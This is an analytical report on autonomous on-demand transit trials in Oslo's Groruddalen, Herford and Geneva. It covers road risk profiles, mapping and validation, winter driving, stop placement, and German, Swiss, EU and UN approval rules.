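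May Mobility plans to put 10,000 automated Volkswagen ID. Buzz vans on the road by 2031, with road tests in early 2027 and the first deliveries to customers by 2028. Mass Transit's *May Mobility* page lists an interface, announced in July 2025, that lets ride-hailing platforms arrange pick-ups and drop-offs with the vans.

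## On-demand service across the Groruddalen valley in Oslo

The public transport authority Ruter set out to run an on-demand service in Groruddalen, a valley of housing estates, business parks and industry north-east of central Oslo. The planned area was more than eight times the one square mile that May Mobility's service covered in Arlington. Two metro lines and the main roads lead along the valley to the city centre, but about 40% of trips stay inside the valley, and for these trips public transport competes poorly with private cars.

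Ruter's Danish partner, Holo, ran five NIO ES8 electric SUVs with a driving system from the Israeli company Mobileye and a safety operator in each car. *D5.2 Large Scale Demonstration Report* (Willoch, Lundestad and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how the area was prepared. It is part of ULTIMO, an EU-funded project with further sites in Germany and Switzerland. Several Ruter employees co-wrote the report, and Ruter also published most of the later figures, so little of the evidence is independent.

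### How big the service area is

Willoch and colleagues give the service area as 22 km² in one passage and 20 km² in another. They put its population at 82,000, which fits their simulation of the service, where 75,800 residents are 92% of the total. *Selvkjøringspiloten*, a Ruter presentation (Harlem, 2026), rounds this to 80,000. Willoch and colleagues also give a population of 140,000, but that matches the whole valley, which they say has about a fifth of Oslo's 690,000 residents.

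Sources also differ on the length of the road network. Willoch and colleagues count about 560 km, and Ruter (2025) counts about 500 km. UKi Media & Events' *Holo in Oslo* says the service covers only about 290 km of the network. Those 290 km are probably the roads that suited Mobileye's system, but the magazine does not explain the figure.

### Six risk profiles

Only some of the valley's roads fit the ODD of Mobileye's driving system. Holo and Ruter began describing the valley's roads with the three classes of ISO 34503, but public data covered only some of the standard's attributes, and nobody could inspect every street. Willoch and colleagues therefore sorted the roads into six profiles, from 1 (lowest risk) to 6 (highest risk), based mainly on the speed limit and the average number of vehicles per day in Norway's national road database.

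| Speed limit | Under 800 vehicles a day | 800 to 3,000 | 3,000 to 9,000 | Over 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1 or 2 | 2 | 3 | – |
| 40 km/h | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 50 or 60 km/h | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 70 or 80 km/h | – | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 90 km/h | – | – | 6 | 6 |

A quiet 30 km/h street counts as profile 1 only if it is one-way or has a raised pavement. A residential street with a 30 km/h limit, 500 vehicles a day, two-way traffic and no pavement belongs in profile 2, like most roads in the valley. A through road with a 50 km/h limit and 12,000 vehicles a day belongs in profile 5.

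The table contradicts the report's written definitions for quiet roads with higher speed limits. A 50 km/h road with 500 vehicles a day is profile 3 in the table, but the definitions put every 50 or 60 km/h road with fewer than 9,000 vehicles a day in profile 4. The same conflict arises between profiles 2 and 3 at 40 km/h. Until somebody resolves this, the higher profile is the safer choice.

The database also caused errors that people had to correct by hand. It does not store junctions as separate features, so the software inferred them from places where road links meet. Because the database stores many private driveways as road links, the software classified their entrances as three-way junctions. The team decided that entrances to single-family houses and car parks are not junctions and removed them from the map. Data on private and municipal roads were also sparse, and some small streets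 appeared to have no pavement. Such an error can move a street from profile 1 to profile 2. Streets with roadworks got a label and need reassessment once the work is finished.

The profiles measure how dangerous a road is in general, not how hard it is for an automated car to drive. The team recorded roundabouts, pedestrian crossings and traffic lights, but these do not affect the profile. In profile 1, the problem was narrow streets. Human drivers there often put two wheels on the pavement to pass a parked car, but Mobileye's software does not allow this because it is illegal. The software also would not cross a double line to pass a badly parked car, so the operator had to take over, according to Ruter's *Adapting Autonomous Vehicle Technology for Public Transport in Norway* (2025).

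The team also estimated a severity and a probability for each risk. The probabilities run from "very likely", one incident in 10,000 km, to "very unlikely", one in a million km. The severity scale is odd because its worst class includes both a death and a traffic jam of more than 30 minutes.

The trial was too small to check most of these estimates. The cars had driven for about 9,000 hours by August 2025, or about 225,000 km if they averaged 25 km/h. If a certain kind of incident never happened in that distance, this would show with 95% confidence only that it happens less than once in 75,000 km. To support a rating of "very unlikely", the cars would have to drive about 3 million km without such an incident.

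### Three months to map, much longer to validate

Mobileye's map contains drivable paths and landmarks. The company builds it with Road Experience Management (REM), a system that collects data from ordinary cars with Mobileye cameras. Holo had five or six cars with these cameras drive the valley's roads for about three months in the summer of 2023 to collect enough data.

Mobileye's quality measure for the data, "RSD 20+", rose from 75% of the service area on 17 July to 97.4% on 28 August. Willoch and colleagues do not define the measure, but its name suggests a minimum of 20 recordings for each stretch of road. If the percentages are shares of the full 560 km of roads, about 15 km still fell short on 28 August. The partners considered the coverage good enough for the next phase.

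Before the cars could carry passengers on a mapped road, Holo had to validate it by driving it with the automated system and checking that both the map and the software's driving rules worked there. Validation was slower than mapping. Holo mapped almost the whole district in one summer, but between October 2023, when the first cars arrived, and September 2024, it validated only the roads between 12 stops, a small part of the district.

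A correct map is not enough, partly because Norway requires drivers to give way to traffic from the right at junctions without signs or markings, which are common in the valley's residential streets. A map can store where this rule applies, but not whether a driver coming from the right will go first or wave the automated car through.

Norway's Institute of Transport Economics (TØI) studied such encounters by recording 3,103 hours of video at 13 places in the valley between January 2024 and February 2025. It analysed 154 winter encounters at T-junctions where the right-hand rule applies. According to Ruter's summary, the cars handled complex traffic much better than the vehicles TØI had studied in the region in 2020–2022. The cars still had difficulty when another road user's intentions were ambiguous or when people followed informal habits instead of the rules. In some of these situations,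 the operator took over. TØI cautions that operators often did so as a precaution or because the test protocol required it, so a takeover does not prove that the software would have failed.

### The permit and the 60 km/h limit

Since January 2018, Norwegian law has allowed trials of automated vehicles with a permit from the Norwegian Public Roads Administration. The permit covers the routes and period given in the application, and the vehicles' registration ends when the permit does. Applicants submit a form with 16 attachments on the technology and its risks, and the authority inspects each vehicle.

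In Groruddalen, the permit covered every road in the service area with a speed limit of up to 60 km/h, as long as a safety operator was on board. In the set model from the first section, the permit defines the set of roads by a rule instead of listing them, so Holo could presumably add a street by validating it, without applying again.

Carrying passengers required a further approval. Holo had to log the place and severity of every takeover and show that the operators' workload stayed acceptable. The authority allowed passengers in a letter dated 24 September 2024.

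The automated car's speed limit allowed it to use most roads in the area, but not two motorways with limits of up to 90 km/h or parts of another main road. Willoch and colleagues describe a trip between a railway station and a supermarket for which a human driver would take the motorway. The automated car had to use a side road where parked cars left only one lane for both directions, which was uncomfortable for passengers and almost doubled the travel time.

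The detour also changed the kind of risk the car faced. The team classifies the motorway as a profile 6 road, but it has clear lane markings and no parked cars. The side road is safer in that a collision there would be slower, but a car is much more likely to need help on it.

Holo and Ruter wanted approval for 90 km/h. In the Ann Arbor example, the stopping distance at that speed is more than twice that at 60 km/h, so the sensors must detect obstacles much earlier. Mobileye had already driven this fast in Israel, Germany and the United States, and planned braking tests in Norway under the UN rules for automated lane keeping. In its August 2025 report, Ruter described the project as capable of 90 km/h without a safety driver, but gave 60 km/h as the speed at which the cars actually drove.

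### What snow does to a stored path

During the first winter, early in 2024, the temperature in Oslo fell to −23.1°C and the snow lay up to 52 cm deep. Snow affected the cars at several stages of the driving task, and the coldest days were not always the most difficult.

Around 0°C, melting snow stuck to the sensors, and operators had to clean them by hand during the trip. The software filtered cold, powdery snow out of the lidar data but couldn't filter heavy, wet snow, so it risked treating snowflakes as obstacles.

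Snow on the ground covered the lane markings and kerbs, and the automated cars sometimes failed to detect snowbanks or recognise them as such. Snowbanks also meant that other cars were parked further into the road. The map still showed the street as it had been in summer, and the automated cars had trouble leaving the drivable path stored in the map.

An example shows why they had to. Suppose a street has two lanes, each 2.75 metres wide, and a car 2 metres wide drives in the middle of its lane, leaving about 37 cm between it and the kerb. If ploughs leave a snowbank 1 metre wide along each kerb, the stored path takes the car through 63 cm of snow. To pass with 30 cm to spare, the car must move 93 cm to the left, which puts it more than half a metre into the oncoming lane. Only 3.5 metres remain between the snowbanks, so two cars of this width can't pass each other. The software must detect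 that the two-way street now has room for only one lane, and make the car take turns with oncoming traffic.

The software used much the same driving rules on ice as on dry roads, although it should have slowed down earlier on ice. If ice halves the available deceleration from 2 to 1 m/s², the braking distance at 30 km/h increases from 17 to 35 metres. A map could store a lower planning speed for winter, but grip can change within hours.

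Ruter compared the weather in the winter of 2024/25 with the share of kilometres that the cars drove themselves. The share fell when the snow was deeper but stayed above 60%. It dropped significantly on days with heavy rain or snowfall, although Ruter's text gives no figure. Operators mostly took over because of poor visibility, snowbanks reaching into the car's path or unclear lane markings. The system could often have continued, but the operators were unsure what it would do or worried that its hesitation would confuse other drivers.

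Mobileye ran separate winter tests with other vehicles in February 2025. It was still working on distinguishing snowbanks from parked vehicles and on changing lanes when snow hides the lines. Its cars also occasionally lost their localisation in snow. The company concluded that reliable winter driving needs a lot of data from where the cars will drive. A limited area helps with this because the same streets fill with snow every year.

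According to Ruter, the service was the only public transport still running during the heaviest snowstorms. Mobileye's *From neighborhoods to networks* (2026) adds that the weather never forced the partners to deactivate a stop. But every car had an operator who could wipe a lidar or drive manually. Without operators, the same weather might well have stopped the service, as cold days would have stopped goMARTI in Minnesota.

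### Choosing where the cars stop

Ruter eventually wants cars to stop anywhere the law allows. It started with about 50 pick-up and drop-off points and later increased the number to 59. Willoch and colleagues chose places that were close to residents and to existing public transport, had good lighting and did not require the car to reverse. Many were in turning areas, car parks or existing bus stops.

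A simulation showed that 59 stops would be too few for most residents, so Ruter raised the number to 135 and simulated the service again. By August 2025, 69 stops were in use. Ruter also published a coverage figure for these stops but did not specify whether it counted residents.

| Longest walk to a stop | Residents, 135 stops (simulated) | Employees, 135 stops (simulated) | Coverage of the 69 stops in use |
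|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 46% | 37% | 17.3% |
| 300 m | 78% | 63% | – |
| 400 m | 92% | 71% | 48.2% |
| 600 m | – | – | 73.6% |

With 135 stops, nearly everybody could reach one within 400 metres, but fewer than half could do so within 200 metres. Much of this difference is geometric. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers 0.126 km², so 135 of them cover 17 km² if none overlap, which is less than the service area. With a radius of 400 metres, they cover up to 68 km², three times the service area. Halving the walking distance therefore takes about four times as many stops, or roughly 540. Ruter wants walks of about 200 metres when it expands the service.

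People can't choose so many stops one by one. Ruter tried an automatic method for Hent, its on-demand service with human drivers, in a neighbouring area of similar size. Via's dispatch software found 2,677 possible stopping points. Ruter then applied a set of restrictions, most of which exclude points within a certain distance of an unsuitable feature:

| Restriction | Distance | Points affected |
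|---|---|---|
| Private road | 7 m | 900 |
| Road with a 50 km/h limit | 13 m | 427 |
| Existing bus stop | 0 m | 282 |
| Bicycle path | 10 m | 264 |
| Road with a limit of 60 km/h or more | 25 m | 115 |
| Tram line | 12 m | 93 |
| Roadworks | 3 m | 75 |
| Roundabout | 20 m | 56 |
| Slip road | 10 m | 48 |

The restrictions removed 1,595 points and left 1,082. The numbers in the table add up to 2,260, so many points must have failed more than one test. With the remaining points, an estimated 91% of residents would still live within 250 metres of a stop, and only 0.7% would live more than 600 metres away.

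Hent's list would probably be even shorter for automated cars, which may not be able to reverse out of a dead end or judge whether a delivery van is about to leave, as a human driver can. Ruter would have to test whether an automated car can reach each point, leave it again and find it when snow covers the kerb. Engineers can use the automatic method to identify where such tests are worthwhile, and run it again when a road changes.

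Virtual stops are also harder for passengers to find. Ruter employees who tested the service in 2024 struggled with the map in the app and found some stops too far from where they wanted to go. One passenger, a wheelchair user who could walk short distances, had to leave the wheelchair behind because it did not fit in the car. The car once dropped this passenger off more than 600 metres from the stop shown in the app, according to interviews by CICERO, a Norwegian climate research institute.

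### Trips, roads and turns

As in Arlington, every ordered pair of stops is a possible trip. The 12 stops of September 2024 allowed 132 trips. About 11 times as many stops, 135, would allow 18,090 trips, which is 137 times as many.

The service could hardly grow if Holo had to validate each trip separately. Passengers later travelled 1.8 km on average, and at that length, driving each of the 18,090 trips once would take about 32,600 km. Driving all 560 km of road once in each direction takes only 1,120 km, because trips share many of their parts.

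The work grows with the distinct roads, turns and stops in the network. Suppose Holo adds one stop at the end of a new side street. With 12 stops already in use, this creates 24 new trips. With 135, it creates 270. In both cases, the engineers have to check the same things:

- the side street in both directions
- the turns into and out of it
- the place where the car stops and sets off again

This means later stops take less work for each trip they add. A new stop on a road that Holo has already validated takes even less, because Holo only has to validate the stop itself.

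The method works only if the parts are independent. If a car has to turn right and then move two lanes to the left within 50 metres, testing each manoeuvre separately does not show whether it can do both in time. Engineers have to treat such a sequence as a single part. They also need to repeat some tests in darkness and snow, and after software updates.

Holo also can't rely on passenger trips for validation, since bookings may rarely require some of the turns. It must drive these on purpose.

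### When the first passengers rode

The sources give different dates for the start of the service, partly because they refer to different events. Mobileye dates the launch of the ride-sharing trial to January 2023, and MOIA (2025), Volkswagen's company for automated transport, also describes an on-demand service that had been on trial since 2023. But the cars did not reach Oslo until October of that year, so January is probably when the project began. Mobileye also counts six cars, whereas Ruter's reports consistently count five.

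| Date | Who was in the cars |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Nobody yet; the first cars arrive in Oslo |
| May or June 2024 | Ruter employees, as test passengers |
| End of 2024 | A limited group of customers |
| 3 February 2025 | The general public |

Willoch and colleagues give both May and June 2024 as the date of the first test rides. Zinckernagel's *State-of-the-art autonomy in Oslo* (2024), a summary of a talk by a Holo manager, mentions the closed customer trial. Harlem gives the exact date of the public opening, and the European Commission's *Self-driving vehicles* (2025) confirms that the public service began in early February. This was later than Ruter had planned in *Fremtidens mobilitet* (2023), which scheduled passengers for 2024.

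### The first year of public service

A passenger enters a start and a destination in an app, which assigns a virtual stop nearby. The car may pick up other people going the same way. The rides were free.

By January 2026, the cars had made 4,300 trips with 5,100 passengers, according to Harlem. That is about 12 trips a day, or two to three per car. The number of stops had risen to 124. Most trips started or ended near metro and railway stations, shopping centres and housing estates, and the longest was 6.8 km.

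Passengers shared 526 of the trips, or 12%. This is slightly more than goMARTI's 8% but far below the 55 to 71% in Arlington. With so few bookings, two people rarely want to travel in the same direction at the same time, so we can't tell much from this figure about whether they would be willing to share. In CICERO's interviews, some people said they would have paid more to ride alone.

The cars drove mostly without passengers, so the trial was mainly a test programme. The 4,300 trips averaged 1.8 km, or about 7,700 km in total. Even at 20 km/h, they would have taken less than 400 hours, while the cars had already driven 9,000 hours by August 2025.

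Harlem gives the share of automated driving as 72%. Ruter defines its automated driving rate as the share of time in automated mode when automated driving is technically possible, excluding known downtime. As with the published share in Arlington, the proportion of all driving time spent in automated mode is probably lower, but Ruter does not publish the hours it excludes.

The 72% figure is hard to reconcile with other descriptions of the same cars. Zinckernagel's late-2024 summary puts the degree of autonomy close to 100%. According to Ruter's final report, the cars needed human intervention only in rare cases. Cautious operators, winter weather or different definitions may explain some of the gap. But if people drove for more than a quarter of the time when the system could have driven, interventions were not rare in the everyday sense.

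### New vans in 2026

On 28 February 2026, Ruter paused the service to replace the cars, which had made more than 5,000 trips, according to a Ruter press release (2026). The replacements are six Volkswagen ID. Buzz vans, a model that May Mobility also plans to use. MOIA supplies the vans and a booking app that it already uses in Hamburg, while Holo remains the operator. Mobileye still supplies the driving system, now in its second generation. Some of the local experience may therefore carry over, but a new vehicle with different sensors still needs its own validation.

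The vans have more room for shared rides and can carry three or four passengers. However, they count as prototypes under European rules, which limit who may ride. Passengers must be at least 15 years old, at least 135 cm tall, and able to get in and out by themselves. People with certain medical conditions, such as those with a pacemaker, can't ride. MOIA is aiming for EU type approval in 2027, which could remove the need for the prototype rules.

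Ruter has delayed the return of the service. In December 2025 it announced a return in June 2026, and in February it was aiming for the end of June or beginning of July. It later moved the opening to September, according to its project page *Autonomous transport on-demand* (2025, with later updates). Viseth (2026), in *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa*, mentions that one van was on show in the coastal town of Arendal in mid-August. It is unclear whether passenger service resumed in September, and no results for the vans are known as of December 2026.

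A safety operator still sits in the driver's seat. Ruter hopes to remove the operator eventually, but the project ends in summer 2027, which leaves little time to validate new vans through a winter and then test them without an operator.

In Stavanger, on Norway's west coast, the roads authority has already allowed a bus from the Turkish manufacturer Karsan to run on a fixed route without a safety driver, according to Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026). The bus had driven the same route for just over three years. The fixed route may not be the only reason this happened in Stavanger before Groruddalen, since the vehicle and driving system also differ. But the bus's engineers could observe every turn on the route thousands of times, while Holo had to spread its cars over a whole valley.

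## Approving a route and an area in Herford and Geneva

In Groruddalen, Oslo, the Norwegian roads authority approved every road with a speed limit up to 60 km/h at once, provided a safety operator was on board. ULTIMO, the EU project behind that trial, has two more sites, Herford in north-western Germany and Geneva. The plan at both was to start on a few streets around a hospital and later run an on-demand service in the countryside. An authority has to examine far more to approve a district than to approve a single route.

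### The hospital route in Herford

Herford has about 67,000 residents and was the ULTIMO project's third choice in Germany. The first district was too small for 15 vehicles, and the second already had a similar shuttle project. Deutsche Bahn (DB), the German railway company, leads ULTIMO and chose a line that would improve access to the hospital, as Connected Automated Driving's *ULTIMO drives transport development in Herford* (2024) reports. DB could not find a suitable Level 4 vehicle in Europe, so it planned to begin with one Level 3 shuttle.

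The line that Willoch and colleagues describe has eleven stops. From the hospital, the shuttle follows a side road with a 20 km/h limit and turns right into Schwarzenmoorstraße, where the limit is 50 km/h. After the limit drops to 30 km/h, the shuttle crosses a roundabout and passes a narrow stretch near a supermarket. It then winds through residential streets, one of them narrow, and turns left into a narrow downhill street at an angle that makes other traffic hard to see. After the last stop, at a nursery school, it turns right into the 50 km/h section again.

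The turns into Schwarzenmoorstraße are difficult because of the difference in speed between the shuttle and other traffic. A shuttle that pulls out from a standstill and accelerates at 1 m/s² needs 11 seconds and 62 metres to reach 40 km/h. A car approaching at 50 km/h covers 154 metres in that time, so it gains 92 metres on the shuttle. If the shuttle's sensors cannot detect cars at least that far to the left, the shuttle may force an approaching car to brake.

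The ODD description for Herford sorts the streets into road profiles, as in Oslo. Profile 1 covers streets up to 30 km/h, profile 2 similar streets up to 50 km/h, and profile 3 country roads from 70 to 100 km/h. The hospital line needs only profiles 1 and 2. Most of its difficult places are missing from them:

| On the route | In the ODD description |
|---|---|
| Two narrow stretches | Streets typically wide enough for two vehicles; parking on both sides possible |
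| A roundabout | Roundabouts included, without a minimum size |
| Two turns into a 50 km/h road | Roads up to 50 km/h included; nothing about the turns |
| A downhill street with a poor view | Slopes very low and negligible; no sight distances |
| Frost in the early morning | Slightly icy surfaces included |
| Fog in autumn and winter | No minimum visibility |

The slope matters most when the road is icy. If the tyres can then provide only 1 m/s² of braking, a shuttle at 20 km/h stops in about 15 metres on level ground. Going down an 8% gradient, it needs about 70 metres, because gravity cancels almost 0.8 m/s² of the braking. Ice and a slope may each be acceptable alone but not together, and a description that treats all slopes as negligible cannot exclude the combination.

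The section on weather has a similar weakness. It gives the average rainfall (890 mm a year), typical gusts (up to 50 km/h) and the months with the most snow, and concludes that the shuttle should cope with them. These figures describe the town's weather, but an ODD would have to state the visibility or wind speed at which this shuttle stops running.

### Three German approvals in order

A 2021 law allows Level 4 vehicles on German public roads, but only in local areas that an authority has approved. The details are in Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance that was last amended in May 2026. A regular service needs three approvals:

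1. **Operating permit.** The manufacturer applies to the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority, for a permit for the vehicle.
2. **Operating area.** The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs the service, defines an area and asks the authority responsible under state law to approve it.
3. **Registration.** The vehicle is registered for road traffic, which in Germany involves a number plate and a certificate.

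For the operating permit, the manufacturer submits a manual, safety and IT security concepts, a functional description and a catalogue of test scenarios. It also has to prove that the vehicle can handle conditions that may occur in its operating area but cannot be reproduced in a test. The KBA checks the IT security measures on a vehicle that the manufacturer provides free of charge.

The vehicle must detect people, animals and objects, predict their movements and choose a suitable manoeuvre. It must assume that other vehicles can brake at up to 10 m/s². A car braking that hard from 40 km/h stops in 6 metres. A shuttle following at the same speed, which reacts in half a second and brakes at 4.9 m/s², needs 18 metres, so it must keep a gap of at least 12 metres. These requirements apply on every road, so the KBA can check them once for all towns.

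The state authority deals with the particular place. The keeper submits a digital map of the road network with a boundary around it, and describes the purpose and conditions of the service. The authority has to establish four things:

- According to its operating permit, the vehicle can do all the driving in this area by itself.
- The roads meet the technical requirements in that permit.
- The service does not impair traffic, and does not endanger people significantly more than ordinary local traffic does.
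- No other public interest, such as protection from noise or emissions, stands in the way.

It disregards unforeseeable events. It can commission an expert assessment of the roads, and can make the keeper pay for further reports.

Comparing a shuttle with local traffic becomes harder as the area grows. Suppose a shuttle is as safe as local traffic at every junction except one, where it is ten times as dangerous. On a line with ten equally busy junctions, its average risk is 1.9 times that of local traffic, which an authority should notice. In a district with 100 equally busy junctions, the average is only 1.09 times that of local traffic. The authority therefore has to check the most dangerous places in a district as well as the average risk.

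The ordinance also sets requirements for the "technical supervisor", German law's term for a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. This differs from remote driving, for which Germany adopted a separate ordinance in 2025. The keeper has to prove that the supervisor's two functions will work at all times throughout the area, so a gap in mobile coverage can make a street unsuitable even if the shuttle can drive it well. Willoch and colleagues expected such gaps on the outskirts of Herford and considered local Wi-Fi or satellite internet to fill them.

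The keeper must declare that it has the necessary staff and equipment. It submits certificates of good conduct and driving licence records for the people responsible, and also a record of traffic offences for the technical supervisor.

The deciding authority depends on the state and the road. A proposed amendment to the 2021 bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, criticised the bill for leaving this unclear. The ordinance still refers to state law, except on federally managed trunk roads, where a federal company is responsible. A line through a residential area involves only the state's authority, but a district crossed by a motorway may also involve the federal company. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry's association, asks for clearer responsibilities and fewer duplicate checks.

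### Extending the area or replacing the vehicle

The area approval depends on the vehicle's operating permit, and several vehicles can share an area approval only if they are of identical construction. What has to be examined again therefore depends on what changes:

| Change | Vehicle permit | Area approval |
|---|---|---|
| New street that the vehicle can already handle | Stays valid | Needed for the new street |
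| New street that requires a change to the vehicle | KBA must approve the change | Needed for the new street |
| Vehicle of a different type | New permit | Needed for the new vehicle, even on the same streets |

DB identified three more areas in Herford. The largest is in the rural north, where the shuttles would run on demand and have to drive faster than 40 km/h. Some of the roads there would probably belong to profile 3. With the values from the Ann Arbor example, the stopping distance grows from 36 metres at 40 km/h to 207 metres at 100 km/h, so a permit for the hospital line would be weak evidence that the same shuttle could serve the north.

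The stops would be easier to check because, according to Willoch and colleagues, on-demand services in Germany can only use stops with fixed locations defined before the service starts. Passengers can choose between these stops but cannot ask to be let out anywhere else, so an authority can inspect every stop in advance.

Shuttle tests in Herford eventually began on 31 March 2025, but not on the hospital line. They used a nine-seat electric minibus from the Austrian manufacturer eVersum, with driving technology from the German supplier ZF. Urban Transport Magazine's *Now in Herford* (2025) gives its top speed in automated mode as 40 km/h, with at least 50 km/h planned. The team expected to spend about four months checking the stored map on the route before passengers could board.

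In September 2025, two of these minibuses began carrying passengers on a loop in the city centre, about a year later than planned. The delay was only partly due to approval, because buying a vehicle also took longer than expected. In 2024, DB was dealing with a manufacturer that had never applied for a German permit.

The service stopped on 31 March 2026 because ZF was ending its development of automated transport systems (*ZF steps back*, Urban Transport Magazine, 2026). DB expected vehicles from other manufacturers later in the year and could imagine using them for an on-demand service. The new vehicles need their own permits, even though the streets are the same. It is unclear whether they had arrived by December.

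### From Belle-Idée to the countryside

Geneva's public transport company, Transports Publics Genevois (TPG), began with Belle-Idée, a hospital site with its own network of low-speed roads. In 2024, TPG's shuttles drove there at Level 4 with an operator on board. TPG also tested virtual stops there.

Champagne, west of Geneva, is an area of villages and vineyards that now also has an industrial estate. Neighbouring Mandement has a large industrial zone with more than 500 companies and a railway station, but little other public transport. TPG ran an on-demand service with human drivers in Champagne and wanted to automate it once suitable vehicles were available.

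Willoch and colleagues sort the roads into five profiles:

| Profile | Where | Speed limit | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Side roads in Belle-Idée | 30 km/h | Very little |
| 2 | Main road in Belle-Idée | 30 km/h | More traffic, including buses |
| 3 | Main roads in Champagne and Mandement | 60 to 90 km/h | High speed and heavy traffic |
| 4 | Villages | 30 to 50 km/h | Pedestrians, sharp bends and narrow places |
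| 5 | Secondary country roads | 50 to 90 km/h | Narrow lanes, poor visibility and people walking at the roadside |

Belle-Idée needs only the two easiest profiles, so two years of good driving there would provide almost no evidence of how a shuttle would handle the other three. In the villages, a vehicle sometimes has to reverse to let another through, and a shuttle that can only go forwards would block the street until the other driver gave way.

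Profile 5 is probably the hardest. Where there is room for only one vehicle, the combined stopping distance of two vehicles that meet must fit within the distance they can see. With the Ann Arbor values, a vehicle at 80 km/h needs 135 metres to stop, so two need a clear view of 270 metres. If a bend reduces the view to 60 metres, each has 30 metres, which allows 36 km/h. The speed limit is therefore a poor guide to a shuttle's speed there, and an engineer would have to store a planning speed for each bend.

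In September 2024, TPG was still seeking approval for the roads and areas in Champagne and Mandement. Willoch and colleagues attribute the delay to the variety of the roads and the size of the area, which at more than 7,000 hectares (70 km²) is over three times the service area in Groruddalen. Elsewhere they give 7,000 hectares for each of the two districts. That figure is more plausible as the combined area, because two districts of that size would cover half the canton of Geneva.

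TPG decided that the automated vehicles in Champagne should share the existing bus stops rather than use virtual ones, because passengers know the existing stops and TPG considers them safer. This leaves fewer stopping places to examine but hardly fewer roads, since bookings can still combine the stops in any order. It also leaves TPG dependent on the municipalities, which own the stops and would have to make them accessible.

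Trips on the on-demand service often cross into France, so the vehicles need approval in both countries. Without French approval, the operator would have to refuse these trips or use detours that stay in Switzerland.

Since 1 March 2025, a Swiss ordinance on automated driving has allowed driverless vehicles on routes that the cantons approve, with people monitoring the vehicles from a control centre. Approving individual routes suits a hospital site with a few roads. In Champagne, the canton would have to approve many connected routes before passengers could travel freely between stops.

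TPG hoped to run shuttles in Belle-Idée without an operator on board by the end of 2025. In April 2025, Urban Transport Magazine reported that operations in Geneva were planned to start in early 2026. In March 2026, regular service there was still described as an aim, and it is unclear whether service has begun since.

### German test permits for streets and networks

Most German trials use a test permit from the KBA instead of the three regular approvals. According to Willoch and colleagues, nobody had applied for a regular operating permit by September 2024. A test permit is usually valid for four years and can be extended. The applicant submits a safety and development concept, shows that its staff are competent and ensures that somebody monitors the vehicle at all times. The state authority still checks the route.

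A recent example is BumbleB, a shuttle that the research institute Fraunhofer IAO operates with Esslingen University of Applied Sciences and the engineering company Bertrandt. From mid-April 2026, it ran regularly on the institute's private campus in Stuttgart. In November, the KBA allowed tests on Nobelstraße, the public street between the campus and the suburban railway, according to idw's *Erprobungsgenehmigung für automatisiertes Shuttle auf öffentlicher Straße* (2026). The announcement names no other street. The partners, who use open-source driving software, needed a year to reach this stage.

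On-demand trials need more roads than fixed-route trials. In KIRA, a trial south of Frankfurt, DB runs cars with Mobileye's driving system and HD maps, and its subsidiary ioki supplies the booking and routing software (EU Urban Mobility Observatory's *KIRA project launches Germany's first autonomous public transport shuttles* (2025)). The trade site EVMagz reports that the cars had driven more than 60,000 km since June 2024 and that the trial had admitted over 1,000 test users. Although passengers book their trips, the cars drive "on defined routes". The trial later expanded to Darmstadt, connecting the rural part of the area to a city.

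*Bahn entwickelt Projekt mit selbstfahrenden Shuttles weiter* (ntv, 2026) reported in September 2026 that KIRA would also replace its cars in Darmstadt and the Offenbach district with shuttles for up to 15 people. The research project ends on 31 December 2026 (Hauslbauer, 2026, *Autonome On-Demand-Verkehre aus Nutzendensicht*), which leaves little time to test the shuttles before the project ends. In Hamburg, the bus company VHH postponed its on-demand trial, with safety drivers and a closed group of users, from the end of 2025 to 2026 (EVMagz).

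In Germany, approval by listed roads and approval by whole areas therefore partly overlap, because the ordinance requires a road network inside a boundary, and this network can be one street or a whole district. A boundary alone is not enough, and neither Nobelstraße nor KIRA's defined routes resemble Norway's approval of every road below a certain speed limit.

### What EU and UN rules leave to local authorities

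The EU has had rules for approving automated driving systems since August 2022. They cover vehicles that carry passengers or goods in a predefined area, vehicles that drive between fixed points on a predefined route, and automated parking. The manufacturer describes the ODD, and the system must detect when it reaches the limits of that ODD and respond safely. The approval is valid throughout the EU, but each country can regulate where the vehicles may drive.

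So far, manufacturers can obtain this approval only for small series. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper from the German parliament's research service, gives the limit as 1,500 vehicles. The European Commission justified the limit partly by the small number of vehicles available. It is no obstacle for a town that wants 15 shuttles, but it restricts the number of vehicles over which a manufacturer can spread the cost of an approval.

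A UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026 and, on that timetable, would not take effect before 2027. It follows a similar approach, in which manufacturers define the ODD and must show through a safety case, an organised argument supported by evidence, that the system is safe within it. National law still governs permission to use particular roads.

### Approving each area or a class of roads

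The main argument for approving a class of roads once is that much of a shuttle's ability does not depend on the town. A shuttle that can detect a cyclist and keep its distance at 40 km/h in Herford can do the same on a similar street in Hamburg. Repeating these tests for every area costs money without making anybody safer, and it favours large operators, which can afford the applications. The parliamentary research service found that researchers and companies consider the lack of internationally harmonised rules the biggest obstacle to selling automated vehicles in large numbers.

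The argument for examining each area is that roads in the same class can differ in ways that matter. Herford's profile 1 describes wide, nearly level streets, but the hospital route includes narrow streets and a slope. In Oslo, errors in the road database could put a street in the wrong profile. A local authority is also more likely to know where parents stop outside a school or which junction floods.

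Such exceptions are much harder to avoid in a district than on a line. Suppose that 2% of junctions, spread at random, have a dangerous feature not covered by their class. A line with 12 junctions has a 78% chance of containing none, while a district with 400 junctions contains eight on average and has about a 0.03% chance of containing none. Approving a district by class alone would therefore almost certainly let a shuttle use some unsuitable junctions, unless the operator has to find and exclude them first.

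This favours dividing the work. The vehicle authority can test once whether a shuttle handles a class of roads, and the local authority can then concentrate on finding roads that do not fit it. German law already divides most of the work this way. For example, when the KBA recognises a permit from another EU country, the permit must specify the "abstract" operating area, meaning the kind of area in which the vehicle can drive by itself. The state authority then only has to judge whether the actual streets match it.

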